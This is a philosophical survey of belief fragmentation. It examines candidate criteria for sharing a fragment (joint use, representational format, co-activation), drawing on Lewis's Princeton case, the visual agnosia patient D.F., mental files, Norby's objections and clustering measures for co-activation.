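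Bjerring and Tang give a general argument to the same effect. If a fragment is a set of possible worlds, as Stalnaker holds, the problem that led him to introduce fragments recurs within each fragment. Suppose that in one fragment someone knows that certain premises express truths and knows the rules needed to derive a conclusion from them. In every world in the fragment, the premises express truths and the rules lead only from truths to truths, so each sentence in the derivation expresses a truth. The person therefore knows the conclusion, however long the derivation.

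Even two premises have infinitely many consequences. From S1 and S2 one can derive "S1 and S2", then "S2 and (S1 and S2)", and so on. To avoid crediting people with believing all of these, a fragmentationist would have to say that two premises and a few inference rules never occur in the same fragment. Bjerring and Tang know of no findings in cognitive science that suggest such extreme fragmentation. Their more serious objection is that it would leave us unable to predict the simplest inferences. If someone knew that Rome is hot, and that if Rome is hot it has many fountains, we would have no reason to expect them to conclude that Rome has many fountains.

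One reply is that someone can know a general rule and still not recognize a case of it. Logic students, for example, often fail to see that a complicated formula has the form of an axiom they know. Bjerring and Tang answer that this typically happens because the student hasn't grasped the formula's structure, whereas their argument is about someone who understands every sentence in the derivation. A defender could say instead that ordinary people don't know general rules at all. But then a first course in logic, which teaches such rules, would put students in a position to know an implausible amount of logic.

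Another solution, from Elga and Rayo, is to let the relevant fragment change as attention moves. They require a fragment to respect only entailments that are obvious given the sentences the person has in mind, and each shift of attention makes new obvious entailments available. A person can then follow a long proof through a series of fragments, none of which has to contain the whole proof. Bjerring and Tang doubt that attention can stop the consequences from accumulating. If someone has S1, S2 and "S1 and S2" in mind, it's unclear why "S2 and (S1 and S2)" should not be in mind too, since it has no new parts. This objection isn't decisive, because someone can have all the parts of something in mind without having the whole in mind, as when they see the letters of an anagram but not the word they spell.

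On Elga and Rayo's account, a logical insight updates the person's current fragment and all their others. Egan, in *Comments on Elga and Rayo*, calls this "super demanding" and suggests that one might instead grade people by how widely their insights spread.

A referee for Bjerring and Tang's paper suggested treating knowledge of a rule as a habit. On this view, someone knows the rule if, when they know A in one fragment and "if A, then B" in another, they generally come to know B in a third. Bjerring and Tang reply that people could have the habit and also know the rule as a piece of information, and their argument relies only on that possibility. The suggestion also raises a problem for the joint-use criterion, because if a single inference can take its premises from two fragments, then joint use isn't what makes beliefs part of the same fragment.

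The best reply is to give up the assumption that a fragment contains everything that follows from its members. Bjerring and Tang's proof depends on this assumption, but the joint-use criterion doesn't. If a chess player uses beliefs about the rules and the position together to see one move ahead, that is enough to put those beliefs in the same fragment, even if the player never works out which move is best. Without the assumption, a failed deduction doesn't mean that the fragment must be smaller.

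Hoek (2023), in *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, also gives up full deductive closure, but without using fragments. On this view, minimally rational people must believe a consequence of one of their beliefs only if it answers part of the question that belief answers. Someone who believes that Italy won by two goals must believe that Italy won, but need not believe every theorem that follows. Even this may require too much, since *Idle Questions* (Kipper and colleagues 2024) argues that the version of the view in Hoek's earlier *Questions in Action* faces very similar problems of logical omniscience.

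### Separate, or just hard to combine

Without that assumption, failed deductions need another explanation. Onofri (2025), in *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, looks for one in how a mind processes representations, and describes a simple machine to show that processing limits need not involve fragments. The machine receives two logical formulas and tries to turn one into the other by applying a rule of inference. If it succeeds within a fixed time, it reports that one entails the other. Otherwise it stops. Suppose it has ten seconds, and needs six to get from formula 1 to formula 2 and another six to get from formula 2 to formula 3. It will report both entailments, but not that formula 1 entails formula 3, because that would take twelve seconds.

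Onofri also uses an example of Stalnaker's, in which a machine receives two whole numbers. One component registers whether the left-hand number is even, and another does the same for the right-hand number. A third component compares their results and controls the output, which indicates whether the sum is even. Two even numbers produce the same output as two odd ones, so although one component has the information that the left-hand number is even, the machine as a whole can never act on it. A fragment guides behavior in at least some situations, so the machine has limited access to its information without being fragmented.

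Stalnaker accepts explanations of this kind for some cases and uses fragments for others. Onofri proposes to explain all cases of limited access without fragments, including Lewis's. Suppose that one of Lewis's fragments contained his beliefs that Nassau Street runs east–west and that the railroad is parallel to it, along with everything that follows from them. That fragment would then include the belief that the railroad doesn't run north–south, and he should sometimes act on that belief. But someone in his position might always head north or south to see more of the railroad. On Onofri's account, Lewis had not yet done the processing needed to reach the conclusion.

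This is more convincing for long proofs than for Lewis, who was a logician and whose deduction had two premises. Onofri grants that Lewis could have drawn the conclusion with enough time and attention. But if whether he is on the street or on the train determines which of his beliefs he attends to, we are close to explaining his behavior by fragments again.

The joint-use criterion can't distinguish the two explanations by itself, because it depends only on whether someone can combine two beliefs, not on why. Changing the circumstances might help to distinguish them. More time, or a board on which to try out moves, would probably improve the bad chess player's choice, but might not help Jack, who can't name his neighbor in 23-H until someone mentions Beatrice Ogden. A limit on processing is the natural explanation if extra time or computing power is enough to remove a failure, while fragmentation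 is more plausible if only a different cue or situation removes it. Going further would require evidence about how human minds process information, such as how much effort particular inferences take. Onofri describes the general form of such an explanation but doesn't provide one for actual people.

### States that combine with almost nothing

Some information in the mind seems to be cut off from nearly all of a person's reasoning. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, uses this isolation and a lack of conscious access to distinguish "subdoxastic" states from the beliefs they help to produce. For example, speakers of a language can tell whether a new sentence is grammatical, perhaps because their minds store the language's grammatical rules. But they can't state these rules or use them to think about anything else.

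Stich imagines someone who comes to believe that if a certain grammatical rule holds, then the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. The person will likely conclude that Chomsky is mistaken if they believe the rule, as a linguist might, but not if their language system merely stores it. Stich calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief, combined with suitable others, can help someone reach almost any other. Stich pictures a large, integrated system of beliefs alongside many special-purpose systems, which have few inferential links to it and probably fewer to one another.

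The joint-use criterion would count each of these systems as a fragment. This division is clearer than any the criterion gives among beliefs, but it doesn't help with the Princeton case. Stich is concerned with the inferences that beliefs could take part in, not those a person can make at once, so all of Lewis's beliefs would be in the one large system.

Isolation also seems to come in degrees. Stich describes subdoxastic states as "largely" isolated, and one of his examples is an intermediate case. The psychologist E. H. Hess showed men two almost identical photographs of a girl, one retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men found her more attractive in the retouched photograph but couldn't say why. Their minds had registered the size of her pupils, and some of them might have become aware of it if asked. Stich concedes that we are less inclined to deny that this state is a belief than to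 deny that stored grammar is. But it is still much less integrated than a belief. If one of the men also believed that her earlobes were larger in the retouched photograph, he would be unlikely to conclude that several of her features were larger.

Isolation can come in degrees without making the division arbitrary. Suppose we could measure what share of a person's beliefs each state can combine with. If stored grammatical rules scored 2 percent or less and beliefs scored 90 or more, every threshold in between would give the same division. If the scores were spread evenly from 2 to 90, the division would depend on where we put the threshold. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* gives some reason to expect a less clear division within belief. It argues that the states behind what people say and the states behind what they do both meet standards such as inferential integration imperfectly.

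### Reasoning with inconsistent beliefs

Joint use is also a problem for fragmentation when people combine beliefs that should be in different fragments. Johnston argues that people sometimes reason with two mutually inconsistent sets of beliefs at once, and that this can be rational. The main example, adapted from Berislav Marušić, is someone who resolves to quit smoking after several failed attempts. His record suggests that he will smoke again, but he can't really plan to quit unless he thinks he will succeed. Johnston concludes that the smoker should believe both that he will smoke again and that he won't, since holding only the first belief would make his resolution pointless and holding only the second would ignore the evidence.

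A fragmentationist could accept this and put the two beliefs in separate fragments. Johnston objects that each decision would then rest on only one of them. In one version of the case, Joseph is deciding whether to make a very expensive bet with a friend that he won't smoke for a month. He would be foolish to ignore how hard he has found it to stop, but he also has to remember that what he does is up to him. Johnston thinks Joseph can decide well only by taking both beliefs into account.

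If Joseph does use both beliefs together, the joint-use criterion puts them in one fragment, and that fragment is inconsistent. We would have to give up either the criterion or the requirement that fragments be consistent. Johnston keeps consistent subsystems of beliefs but associates them with "modes of reasoning". These are collections of rules and habits that people build up around a common kind of problem, such as finding their way around a town. Within a mode, people can draw the usual logical consequences of their beliefs. They can't do so freely across modes, because they could then infer anything from a contradiction. Johnston doubts that there is a fully general rule for what they may infer across modes.

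One could also deny that Joseph fully believes either thing. Perhaps he is 60 percent confident that he will smoke again, which involves no contradiction. Johnston briefly replies that it's unclear how such a figure would be the right response to Joseph's evidence or help him decide what to do. But it could help him decide whether to bet. If he stands to win or lose the same amount, he should expect to gain money if his chance of lasting the month once he has made the bet is above 50 percent, and to lose money if it is below.

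Even if Joseph has both beliefs, he may not use them as joint premises. The belief that he will smoke counts against the bet, and the belief that he won't counts in favor of it. He weighs these considerations against each other rather than deriving a conclusion from the two beliefs combined, as Ruth does when reasoning about the ferry's schedule. His beliefs share a fragment if his whole deliberation is one episode of reasoning, but they may not if the case for the bet and the case against it are separate episodes. The joint-use criterion therefore needs a way to divide reasoning into episodes, much as an access table needs a way to divide situations into conditions.

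## Shared representational format

The third criterion puts two pieces of information in the same fragment when the representations that carry them have the same format. Shared access and joint use instead concern what a person can do with the information.

There are several ways someone might know that the post office is north of the church. A sentence-like representation has parts that stand for the two buildings and for the relation between them, and swapping the parts that stand for the buildings changes its meaning. A map-like representation has a symbol for the post office above a symbol for the church. A motor representation might be the routine of leaving the church, turning left and walking two blocks.

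Each format makes some things easy and others hard. Anyone who adds a school to the map has to choose a location for it, and can then see where it is relative to both buildings. But an ordinary map can't easily show that the school is either north or south of the church, which a short sentence can express. The walking routine gets the person to the post office, but they may have to repeat the walk, or at least imagine it, to work out which direction they went. So it would not be surprising if people often failed to combine information in different formats.

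### Tying shoes and steering bicycles

Elga and Rayo ask readers whether they loop the lace around their right thumb when they tie their shoes. Some people who tie their shoes every day can't say immediately. Elga and Rayo explain that the information is part of a motor sequence, and that a person must tie a shoe or imagine doing so to extract it. This is a good case for the format criterion, because the format explains both why the question is hard and what would help to answer it.

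Elga and Rayo's other everyday example is cycling. All competent cyclists typically begin a right turn by steering left, but Elga and Rayo say that most would say they start by steering right. They cite a physicist on how bicycles turn, but no survey of what cyclists say. If Elga and Rayo are right, cyclists resemble Lewis in Princeton, since they use one answer when riding and give a contrary one when explaining how they turn.

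It's less clear that the cyclist's skill includes the information that one steers left. The routine may begin with a slight push on the handlebar, which the cyclist doesn't represent as steering in any direction. Elga and Rayo do count it as information, and they suggest that the difference between knowing how to do something and knowing that something is the case might depend on which actions the information is available for. But if so, the boundary depends on access conditions, and format at most explains why it falls where it does.

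### What D.F. could and couldn't do

A patient known to researchers as D.F. can put a card through a slot but can't report the slot's angle. In 1988, when she was 34, carbon monoxide from a water heater damaged her brain. She could still see colors and textures, but she could no longer recognize objects by their shape.

Milner, Perrett and colleagues (1991), in *Perception and action in 'visual form agnosia'*, reported that a patient with visual form agnosia failed at simple judgments of shape and orientation but used visual patterns surprisingly well to control her hand as she reached for things. Goodale, Milner and colleagues (1991), in *A neurological dissociation between perceiving objects and grasping them*, found that she guided her hand and fingers accurately toward objects whose size, shape and orientation she failed to perceive. Milner (2017), in *How do the two visual streams interact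 with each other?*, describes these tests and a later one with irregular flat shapes.

| Feature | When she had to judge it | When she had to act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of a slot | Her reports bore little or no relation to the angle, and she couldn't match it with a card while keeping her arm still | She put her hand or a card into the slot, and began turning her hand as soon as it moved |
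| Width of a block | The gap she showed between finger and thumb was unrelated to the width | Her grip opened wider for wider blocks before she touched them |
| Outline of a flat shape | She couldn't tell one shape from another | She placed her finger and thumb where they would hold it steadily |

D.F. used her hands for the tasks in both columns. Holding a card at the same angle as a slot and pushing it through the slot are both movements, so the boundary isn't between words and movements.

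In *One brain*, Goodale and Milner (2006) explain D.F.'s performance with two brain networks. The ventral stream, which runs toward the temporal lobe, supports recognition, visual memory and planning. The dorsal stream, which runs toward the parietal lobe, guides movements as people make them. Her accident severely damaged the ventral stream.

The two streams may well use different formats, but her performance doesn't establish this. Milner defines the streams largely by their outputs and by the "consumers" of those outputs, the other brain regions that use them. Both streams could carry the slot's angle in the same format and deliver it to different regions.

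### What later work disputes

Goodale and Milner wrote in 2006 that D.F. posted the card "without error", but later comparisons were less favorable. *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis* (Whitwell, Milner and Goodale, 2014) discusses a study in which Himmelbach and colleagues compared D.F.'s earlier results with those of 20 healthy people of her age. She posted the card slightly but significantly worse than they did, and she chose poorer places to grip the irregular shapes. Her grip on rectangular blocks fell within their range, but Whitwell and colleagues found a modest deficit in this task too when they examined several studies. Her estimates of the blocks' widths were still no better than chance, so the gap between judging and acting remained very large.

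Researchers disagree more about how she manages to grasp things. When Schenk used a mirror to show her an object that appeared to be within reach but wasn't there to touch, her grip no longer varied with the object's width. Schenk concluded that she normally makes up for poor vision by using what she feels when her fingers close on an object to guide later attempts. Whitwell and colleagues reply that reaching for something one can't touch is only pretending to grasp it. They point out that healthy people's grips also change in this task and come to resemble their deliberate estimates of width.

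If Schenk is right, D.F.'s success depends on combining sight with touch, which makes it harder to attribute to a single visual format for action. She also has some damage to her dorsal stream, and Hesse and Schenk (2013) report in *Grasping and Pointing in Visual Periphery* that she reaches and grasps poorly when the target is at the edge of her vision. She is therefore not a clean example of one intact network working without the other.

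The effect of a delay may matter more for a theory of belief than any of this. When the experimenters took an object away and, two seconds later, asked D.F. to show how she would have picked it up, her grip did not reflect its width. Healthy people's grips still reflect the width after 30 seconds. Goodale and Milner infer that the dorsal stream has no visual memory. Information that disappears so quickly is more like a passing perception than a belief. Shoe-tying is better evidence about fragments of belief, because people retain information about how to tie their shoes for decades.

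### Same format, different fragments

Two pieces of information can have the same format and still belong to different fragments. Lewis's two fragments are both map-like if Egan's talk of two maps is literally true, and both sentence-like if Lewis instead represents the streets in sentences, so format doesn't separate them in either case. Format also doesn't separate the belief that it's raining from the belief that rain stops the game, since someone might have learned both from similar sentences.

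The format criterion also gives too few fragments. If there were only three formats, nobody could have more than three fragments. *Against dispositionalism* (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum 2017) holds that beliefs are relations to structured mental representations. If these were all sentence-like, the criterion would put all of a person's beliefs into one fragment, including those that contradict each other.

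One could distinguish more formats. Some people can type a password but can't write it down, so perhaps typing and handwriting use different motor formats. But if each failure like this justifies another format, "format" becomes another name for the task in which the information is available. The formats in some representations are also hard to count. A street map with printed names is partly map-like and partly sentence-like, and so may be a mental map of Princeton with one street labeled "Nassau Street".

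### Different formats, one inference

People also often combine information across formats. In an example from Goodman and Gray's *Mental Filing*, a birdwatcher sees a bird fly across the sky and notices first its yellow bill and then its graduated tail. The birdwatcher knows that yellow-billed cuckoos have both, and concludes that the bird is one. The knowledge about cuckoos might have come from a book, while the birdwatcher sees the bill and tail directly.

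A defender could answer that the birdwatcher first turns what they see into a sentence-like judgment, such as "that bird has a yellow bill", and reasons only from such judgments. This may be true, but then a difference in format separates two pieces of information only when the person can't convert one into the other. The shoe-tyer can convert the motor sequence into an answer by imagining the movements, and we would need to know how quickly they must do this for the two to count as one fragment. The criterion then depends on what people can do at once, as the joint-use criterion does.

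Grasping shows another kind of combination. Milner describes an experiment in which researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt parts of healthy people's brains. Disrupting an area of the dorsal stream impaired grasping with or without a delay, but disrupting an area of the ventral stream impaired it only after a delay. To grasp a remembered object, people apparently need a stored perception of it as well as the system that controls the hand. Even some immediate actions may need both streams. When D.F. tried to post a T-shaped object through a T-shaped hole, she succeeded about half the time, and when she failed she was nearly always off by about 90 degrees. She seems to have used one edge of the hole but been unable to combine it with the other.

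So sharing a format is neither necessary nor sufficient for sharing a fragment, though it may explain some of the boundaries between fragments. The motor format of shoe-tying makes a question about thumbs hard to answer, whereas Jack's trouble with his neighbor's name depends more on which cue he gets. The two phone books have the same format and differ only in order. There is no reason to expect every boundary to have the same cause, and defining fragments by format would leave out boundaries with other causes.

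### Fragments and mental files

A fragment differs from a mental file, although writers sometimes use one term for the other. A mental file gathers a person's information about one object, such as everything Jack takes to be true of Beatrice Ogden. Psychologists apply a related notion to vision. *Mental Files* (Murez and Recanati 2016) describes experiments in which a letter appears in a box, disappears while the box moves, then reappears. People name the letter faster if it reappears in the same box, which suggests that the visual system had stored the letter in a file for that box.

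A mental file can hold information in more than one format. In *Mental Filing Systems*, Clarke (2022) notes that a paper file can hold text, diagrams and photographs. Clarke also borrows an example from Ruth Millikan, in which someone at a party keeps track of a woman called Kate by her face and voice, and later by what friends say about her. All of this information can go into one mental file.

Files and fragments also explain different mistakes. *Mental Files* (Recanati 2021) describes someone who thinks that the novelist Émile Ajar is a genius and that Romain Gary is a has-been, although Ajar was Gary's pseudonym. This person has two files on one man, but needn't be fragmented. They can think about both opinions at once, and even argue that Ajar is the better writer. They just don't know that Ajar is Gary. Lewis, by contrast, knew that the Nassau Street he walked along was the one he thought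 about on the train.

Lewis's case, however, is a problem for a theory that has files but no fragments. Murez and Recanati cite the principle that no minimally rational person believes both that something has a property and that it lacks it while thinking of it in the same way. Files are supposed to be these ways of thinking. On Egan's account, Lewis believes in one fragment that Nassau Street runs east–west and in another that it doesn't. If he has one file for the street, he violates the principle. Giving him two files would avoid this but wrongly suggest that he took Nassau Street for two streets. More plausibly, he has one file whose contents vary between fragments, and the principle applies only within a fragment.

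Murez argues in *Belief Fragments and Mental Files* that fragments and files have distinct but complementary roles, and defends a model of belief that includes both. Files also face the dilemma that Murez sees for fragments, of either explaining too little or risking refutation by experiment. Both explain too little if talk of them only redescribes behavior, as Norby thinks talk of fragments does. If they are supposed to be real structures in the mind, experiments might show that the mind has no such structures. The format criterion faces both problems. If fragments are formats that never mix, ordinary grasping from memory already counts against them. If people can convert one format into another whenever they need to, it's unclear what the formats explain.

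### Things or relations

Goodman and Gray try to avoid the problem for files by arguing that people do mental *filing* without having mental *files*. The birdwatcher is disposed to treat the yellow bill and the graduated tail as belonging to one bird, without needing the further premise that it's the same bird. This disposition is reasonable because it comes from watching the bird continuously, which is a reliable way of getting information about a single thing. Goodman and Gray think these relations between representations explain the inference, and a container for them would add nothing to the explanation.

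Containers also raise an awkward question about where to store beliefs that involve two people. The belief that Anna loves Ben could go in the file on Anna, the file on Ben, or both. In *Mental Filing, Continued…*, Goodman and Gray observe that if the mind stored it twice, we might expect some interventions to destroy one copy and leave the other. They don't deny that this could happen, but they complain that philosophers who believe in files don't try to find such effects.

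Clarke replies that something must cause people's dispositions to make these inferences. For Clarke, a file is whatever in the mind links a collection of properties to one object in a way that produces the inferences, however the brain does it. Anyone who rejects files must therefore deny that people have the dispositions or accept that nothing causes them. Goodman and Gray answer that Clarke sometimes seems to be defending only the claim that some functional organization makes filing possible. They accept this claim but reject a specific structure, a collection of properties that the person believes an object to have, and they find nothing in Clarke's explanation that depends on it.

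The same argument would have us infer the existence of fragments from too little evidence. Something causes Lewis to steer by one map on Nassau Street and by another on the train, but it doesn't follow that his mind contains two objects with beliefs inside them. The causes could also differ from case to case, as they seem to for Jack and the shoe-tyer. We can predict what Lewis will do if we know which pieces of information guide him together, and when.

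A theory of fragments that uses only relations needs a more complicated relation than a theory of files does. If each entry is in only one file, a list of which pairs of entries go together is enough to identify the files, but such a list isn't enough to identify overlapping fragments, as the Princeton beliefs showed.

The case for treating fragments as things would be stronger if the mind stored them separately. *The Fragmentation of Belief* (Bendaña and Mandelbaum, 2021) treats fragmentation as a question about how the mind organizes stored information. Ruth's beliefs suggest what evidence of separate storage might look like. Her belief that Founders' Day is May 14 is in two fragments, one with the ferry schedule and one with her job interview on the 14th. Suppose she learns while checking the schedule that the town has moved the holiday to May 15. If she has one copy of the belief, she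 should now say that the ferry doesn't run on the 15th and that she is free on Founders' Day. If she has two copies and has revised only the one with the ferry schedule, she will get the ferry right but still say that she's busy on the holiday.

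## Activation on the same occasions

On the fourth criterion, two beliefs share a fragment when they tend to guide what the person thinks or does on the same occasions. This idea is attractive because we could tell which of Lewis's beliefs go together from a record of which ones he used each day, without working out what he would have done in situations he never faced.

An access table also covers situations in which a belief is available but not used, so it can disagree with the activation criterion. Suppose Lewis takes the train forty times and relies on his belief about the tracks every time. Someone asks him about Nassau Street on only two of the rides, so he uses his belief that the street and the tracks are parallel just twice. Egan puts the two beliefs in one fragment because both are available to Lewis on all forty rides. But they are active together on only 5 percent of the rides,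 so the activation criterion would probably separate them.

Two beliefs may also be active at different times because they are seldom useful together. Egan points out that people driving around Baltimore don't need their beliefs about the layout of New Brunswick. Even someone who could recall everything they knew at every moment would use one set of beliefs in one city and another set in the other. A driver who couldn't recall the layout of New Brunswick while in Baltimore would show the same pattern, but only this driver has the kind of limitation that fragments are meant to explain.

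The record could distinguish the two drivers only if it were limited to occasions on which both beliefs would have helped. The football fan who sets out for the stadium in the rain needs both of his beliefs and doesn't act on them, so his trip would count against putting them in one fragment. An ordinary drive through Baltimore wouldn't count either way. But choosing these occasions requires judging what people could have done with beliefs they didn't use, so the criterion would no longer rely on the record alone.

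### Two fragments at once

The criterion's results also depend on what counts as an occasion. Egan describes a chess player, Ron, who plays well while giving bad advice. If an occasion is a stretch of time, the sound beliefs behind Ron's moves and the unsound ones behind his advice are active on exactly the same occasions, so the criterion would wrongly put them all in one fragment.

Johnston suggests dividing this kind of case by episodes of reasoning instead of by situations, because the moves and the advice come from different reasoning processes. That separates Ron's beliefs, but episodes are hard to tell apart, which is also a problem for the joint-use criterion. Ron's case also poses a problem for Bendaña and Mandelbaum's hypothesis that two fragments with inconsistent information will merge if both become active at once. Ron's fragments have apparently been active together for many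 games without merging.

### Octopuses and spiders

Any theory based on activation should explain what makes a fragment active. Norby's *Against fragmentation* argues that fragmentationists can't do this without making fragments either trivial or unnecessary. The argument starts from the question of what fragments might be psychologically.

Norby provisionally treats beliefs as stored memories. How easily a person can retrieve a memory depends on how recently they last retrieved it, how often they have rehearsed it, and whether there is a suitable cue. For example, someone who can't remember the capital of Oregon may recall it when given the letters "Sal". The next premise is that different memories have different cues, even when the same memory system stores them.

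Norby's example relies on evidence that the brain has separate systems for knowledge about living things and knowledge about inanimate things such as tools. Beliefs about octopuses and beliefs about spiders both belong to the first system. Even so, a picture of an octopus might activate what someone knows about octopuses but not their ideas about spiders. This person might also believe that octopuses have eight legs, that octopuses aren't arachnids, and that every creature with eight legs is an arachnid. The picture could lead them to act on the first two beliefs and ignore the third, much as Magellan acts on some of his beliefs about the streets and ignores others. A fragmentationist would have to put the third belief in a different fragment from the first two, although all three are in the same memory system. Norby concludes that fragments cut across the divisions that psychologists recognize.

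The premises about memory are plausible, but they show only that fragments aren't whole memory systems. Few fragmentationists have thought they were, and Elga and Rayo explicitly don't match the rows of an access table to separate modules of the mind. Johnston, summarizing Norby, gives a somewhat different reason for the mismatch. Psychologists divide beliefs by subject matter, while fragmentationists need to separate beliefs about the same thing, such as the direction of one street. This counts against identifying fragments with large systems devoted to one subject, but fragments could still be smaller structures inside those systems.

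In a footnote, Norby rejects the idea that fragments are groups of closely linked beliefs in a network of associations, though the two somewhat resemble each other. In the model of such a network that the psychologists Allan Collins and Elizabeth Loftus proposed in 1975, activity spreads from one item in memory to others linked to it, so that thinking of an octopus might bring squid to mind. Norby objects that two beliefs can be close in one respect and distant in another, just as two memories can share some of their cues but not all. The links may also be temporary, hold only in a particular context, or be stronger in one direction than in the other.

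These are good reasons to doubt that a network has a fixed partition, but Lewis didn't want one. If fragments overlap, we should expect beliefs to share only some of their cues. Links that are stronger in one direction aren't a serious problem either, since we could average the two directions. Temporary links are a bigger problem, because a person's fragments would change as the links did, though perhaps fragments do change. Links also vary in strength, so we would still have to decide how strong they must be to hold a fragment together.

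Norby then considers treating fragments as only a useful way of modeling people, whatever happens in their heads. On this reading, two beliefs are in different fragments if they are active and in use under different circumstances. But Norby has just argued that any two memories will generally have different cues. If so, nearly every belief would be in its own fragment. A workable definition therefore has to depend on how much the circumstances differ.

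### Is the law about fragments empty?

According to what Norby calls the classical view, people act as if their beliefs were true. Magellan can't always do this, because his three beliefs about the streets are inconsistent. A fragmentationist can replace the classical view with what Norby calls the Fragmented Belief Law: whenever the fragment containing a belief is active, you will be disposed to think and act as if that belief is true.

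Norby objects that the only available account of what makes a fragment "active" is that it is guiding the person's behavior. Being guided by a belief includes being disposed to act as if it is true. So the law amounts to the claim that when a person is disposed to act as if something is true, they are disposed to act as if it is true.

This seems right for a fragment that contains just one belief, but not for a fragment with several. Norby's fragmentationist puts Magellan's beliefs about which way Apple Street and Banana Street run in one fragment. When Magellan gives directions that depend on the first belief, the law therefore predicts that he will also rely on the second if he needs it. If he didn't, the grouping would be wrong. For this to be a real prediction, we must have grouped his beliefs before we saw what he did. If we regroup them each time he surprises us, Norby's objection succeeds.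 Egan has a similar worry and thinks there should be some pattern of behavior that would make it inappropriate to explain what a person does by their beliefs.

Psychologists also use "activation" for a process in the mind or brain, which they can study without defining it by what people go on to do. Norby replies that knowledge can be active in this sense without affecting later behavior, which would make the law false instead of empty. But a generalization with exceptions can be useful. If active beliefs guided people in nine out of ten cases where they were relevant, it would be worth knowing which beliefs were active.

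Fragmentationists might instead state the actual conditions of activation in the law. Johnston doubts that Norby's objection is fatal, because fragmentationists could still supply these conditions. Johnston notes that Christopher Cherniak, an early fragmentationist, looked to the study of memory for them, and Bendaña and Mandelbaum have since proposed some. But Norby thinks that once we know the conditions under which particular beliefs become active, we no longer need fragments. *Implicit Bias and the Fragmented Mind*, which discusses biases that conflict with people's explicit attitudes, poses a related dilemma. If beliefs are dispositions, fragmentation only restates what it should explain, and if they are stored representations, the explanation comes from access, not fragmentation.

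I think this depends on whether beliefs become active in groups.

If each of a person's 1,000 beliefs became active under its own conditions, we would need 1,000 lists of conditions, and fragments would add nothing. If the beliefs fell into 20 groups whose members became active together, we would need only 20 lists and a record of each belief's group. Fragments would then shorten the description, which is roughly what Elga and Rayo ask of a good access table. Knowing an untested belief's group would also help us predict when it would become active.

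### Believing and merely accepting

A theory of belief meant to apply to every kind of believer can't include conditions that hold only for human memory. Norby thinks such a theory can claim only that if you believe something, you will in some circumstances behave as if it is true. Norby calls this claim the Modest Generalization and argues that it is too weak, because it is also true of things people don't believe.

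The example comes from Stalnaker, who distinguishes believing something from merely accepting it for some purpose. Suppose someone tells you that the man with the gold tooth stole their hat. You know the tooth isn't gold, but you go along with the description to keep the conversation moving. During this conversation, you behave as if the tooth is gold. People also behave as if something is true when they assume it for the sake of argument or are absorbed in a game of pretense.

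The classical view avoids this problem because it requires a believer to act as if the belief is true across a wide range of circumstances, and you stop treating the tooth as gold when the conversation ends. But it doesn't explain the Magellan case. Norby allows that a fragmentationist might distinguish belief from acceptance in another way, such as by what causes each state, but thinks this would miss a real difference in how the two affect behavior.

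Behavior may differ even during the conversation. If someone offered you a bet that the tooth was gold, you would turn it down, whereas Lewis on the train would presumably bet that the tracks run north–south. Betting is a less clear test for Ron, whose bets might follow his advice or his moves depending on how someone phrased the question.

In any case, the objection targets a theory of what belief is. A criterion for the same-fragment relation only has to group states we already take to be beliefs. Acceptance still matters in practice, because a record based only on what you say and do would include the claim about the gold tooth among your active beliefs.

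### What a measure of co-activation needs

To show which beliefs are active, a useful measure needs evidence beyond the behavior it is supposed to explain. It should also group beliefs using one set of occasions and then predict what happens on others. Both requirements follow from Norby's objection, but they don't determine how to calculate a score.

The 70 percent rule mentioned earlier uses a common score called the Jaccard index, which is the number of occasions on which both beliefs are active divided by the number on which at least one is. The score ranges from 0, when the beliefs are never active together, to 1, when neither is ever active without the other.

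Two unrelated beliefs can score highly just because each is active most of the time. If each is active on 90 percent of occasions, both will be active on about 81 percent and at least one on about 99 percent, for a score of 0.82. If each is active on 10 percent of occasions, the score is only about 0.05.

The index also works poorly for beliefs that people need all the time. Suppose a basic belief about space is active on all of 1,000 occasions and a belief about one street is active on eight of them. The score is 0.008, although the belief about the street is never active without the other. Dividing instead by the number of occasions on which the less active belief is active gives a score of 1. But then the basic belief would share a fragment with every other belief, which is acceptable if fragments can overlap but not if each belief has to be in only one.

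### Fourteen weeks in a garden

Even if we agree on a score, the number of fragments depends on how we use the scores to group beliefs. Suppose a gardener uses four beliefs over a fourteen-week season, and each week counts as one occasion. The belief that late frost kills seedlings (*frost*) is active in weeks 1–8, the belief that slugs feed at night (*slugs*) in weeks 3–10, the belief that beans need poles (*poles*) in weeks 5–12, and the belief that the rain barrel empties quickly (*barrel*) in weeks 7–14.

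*Frost* and *slugs* are both active in six weeks, and at least one of them is active in ten, so their score is 0.6. The other neighboring pairs have the same score. Beliefs two places apart, such as *frost* and *poles*, share four weeks out of twelve and score 1/3. *Frost* and *barrel* share two weeks out of fourteen and score 1/7.

Single linkage and complete linkage are two standard rules for forming groups. Both start with every belief on its own and repeatedly join the two most similar groups, until no two groups have a similarity that reaches a chosen threshold. Single linkage defines the similarity of two groups as the highest score between a member of one and a member of the other, while complete linkage uses the lowest such score.

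With a threshold of 0.5, single linkage gives one fragment. *Frost* joins *slugs*, *slugs* joins *poles*, and *poles* joins *barrel*, even though *frost* and *barrel* are hardly ever active together.

Complete linkage gives either two or three fragments, depending on which of the three pairs tied at 0.6 joins first. If *frost* and *slugs* join first, *poles* and *barrel* join next, and the process stops with two fragments because the lowest score between the two pairs is 1/7. Starting with *poles* and *barrel* gives the same result. But if *slugs* and *poles* join first, neither of the other beliefs can join them, since each scores only 1/3 with one member of the pair, and three fragments remain. The result could therefore depend on the order in which a computer happens to list the beliefs.

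Letting fragments overlap avoids the tie. We can count as a fragment every largest group in which all the pairs reach the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, this gives the three neighboring pairs, but which fragments we get still depends on the threshold.

| Threshold | Single linkage | Complete linkage | Overlapping groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 or 3 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
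| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a threshold of 0.3, complete linkage always gives two fragments, but ties mean the beliefs can be split in three different ways. The result also depends on the score. Dividing by the number of weeks in which the less active belief is active raises the score of neighboring beliefs from 0.6 to 0.75, so at a threshold of 0.7, single linkage gives one fragment instead of four. If the whole season counts as a single occasion, every pair scores 1.

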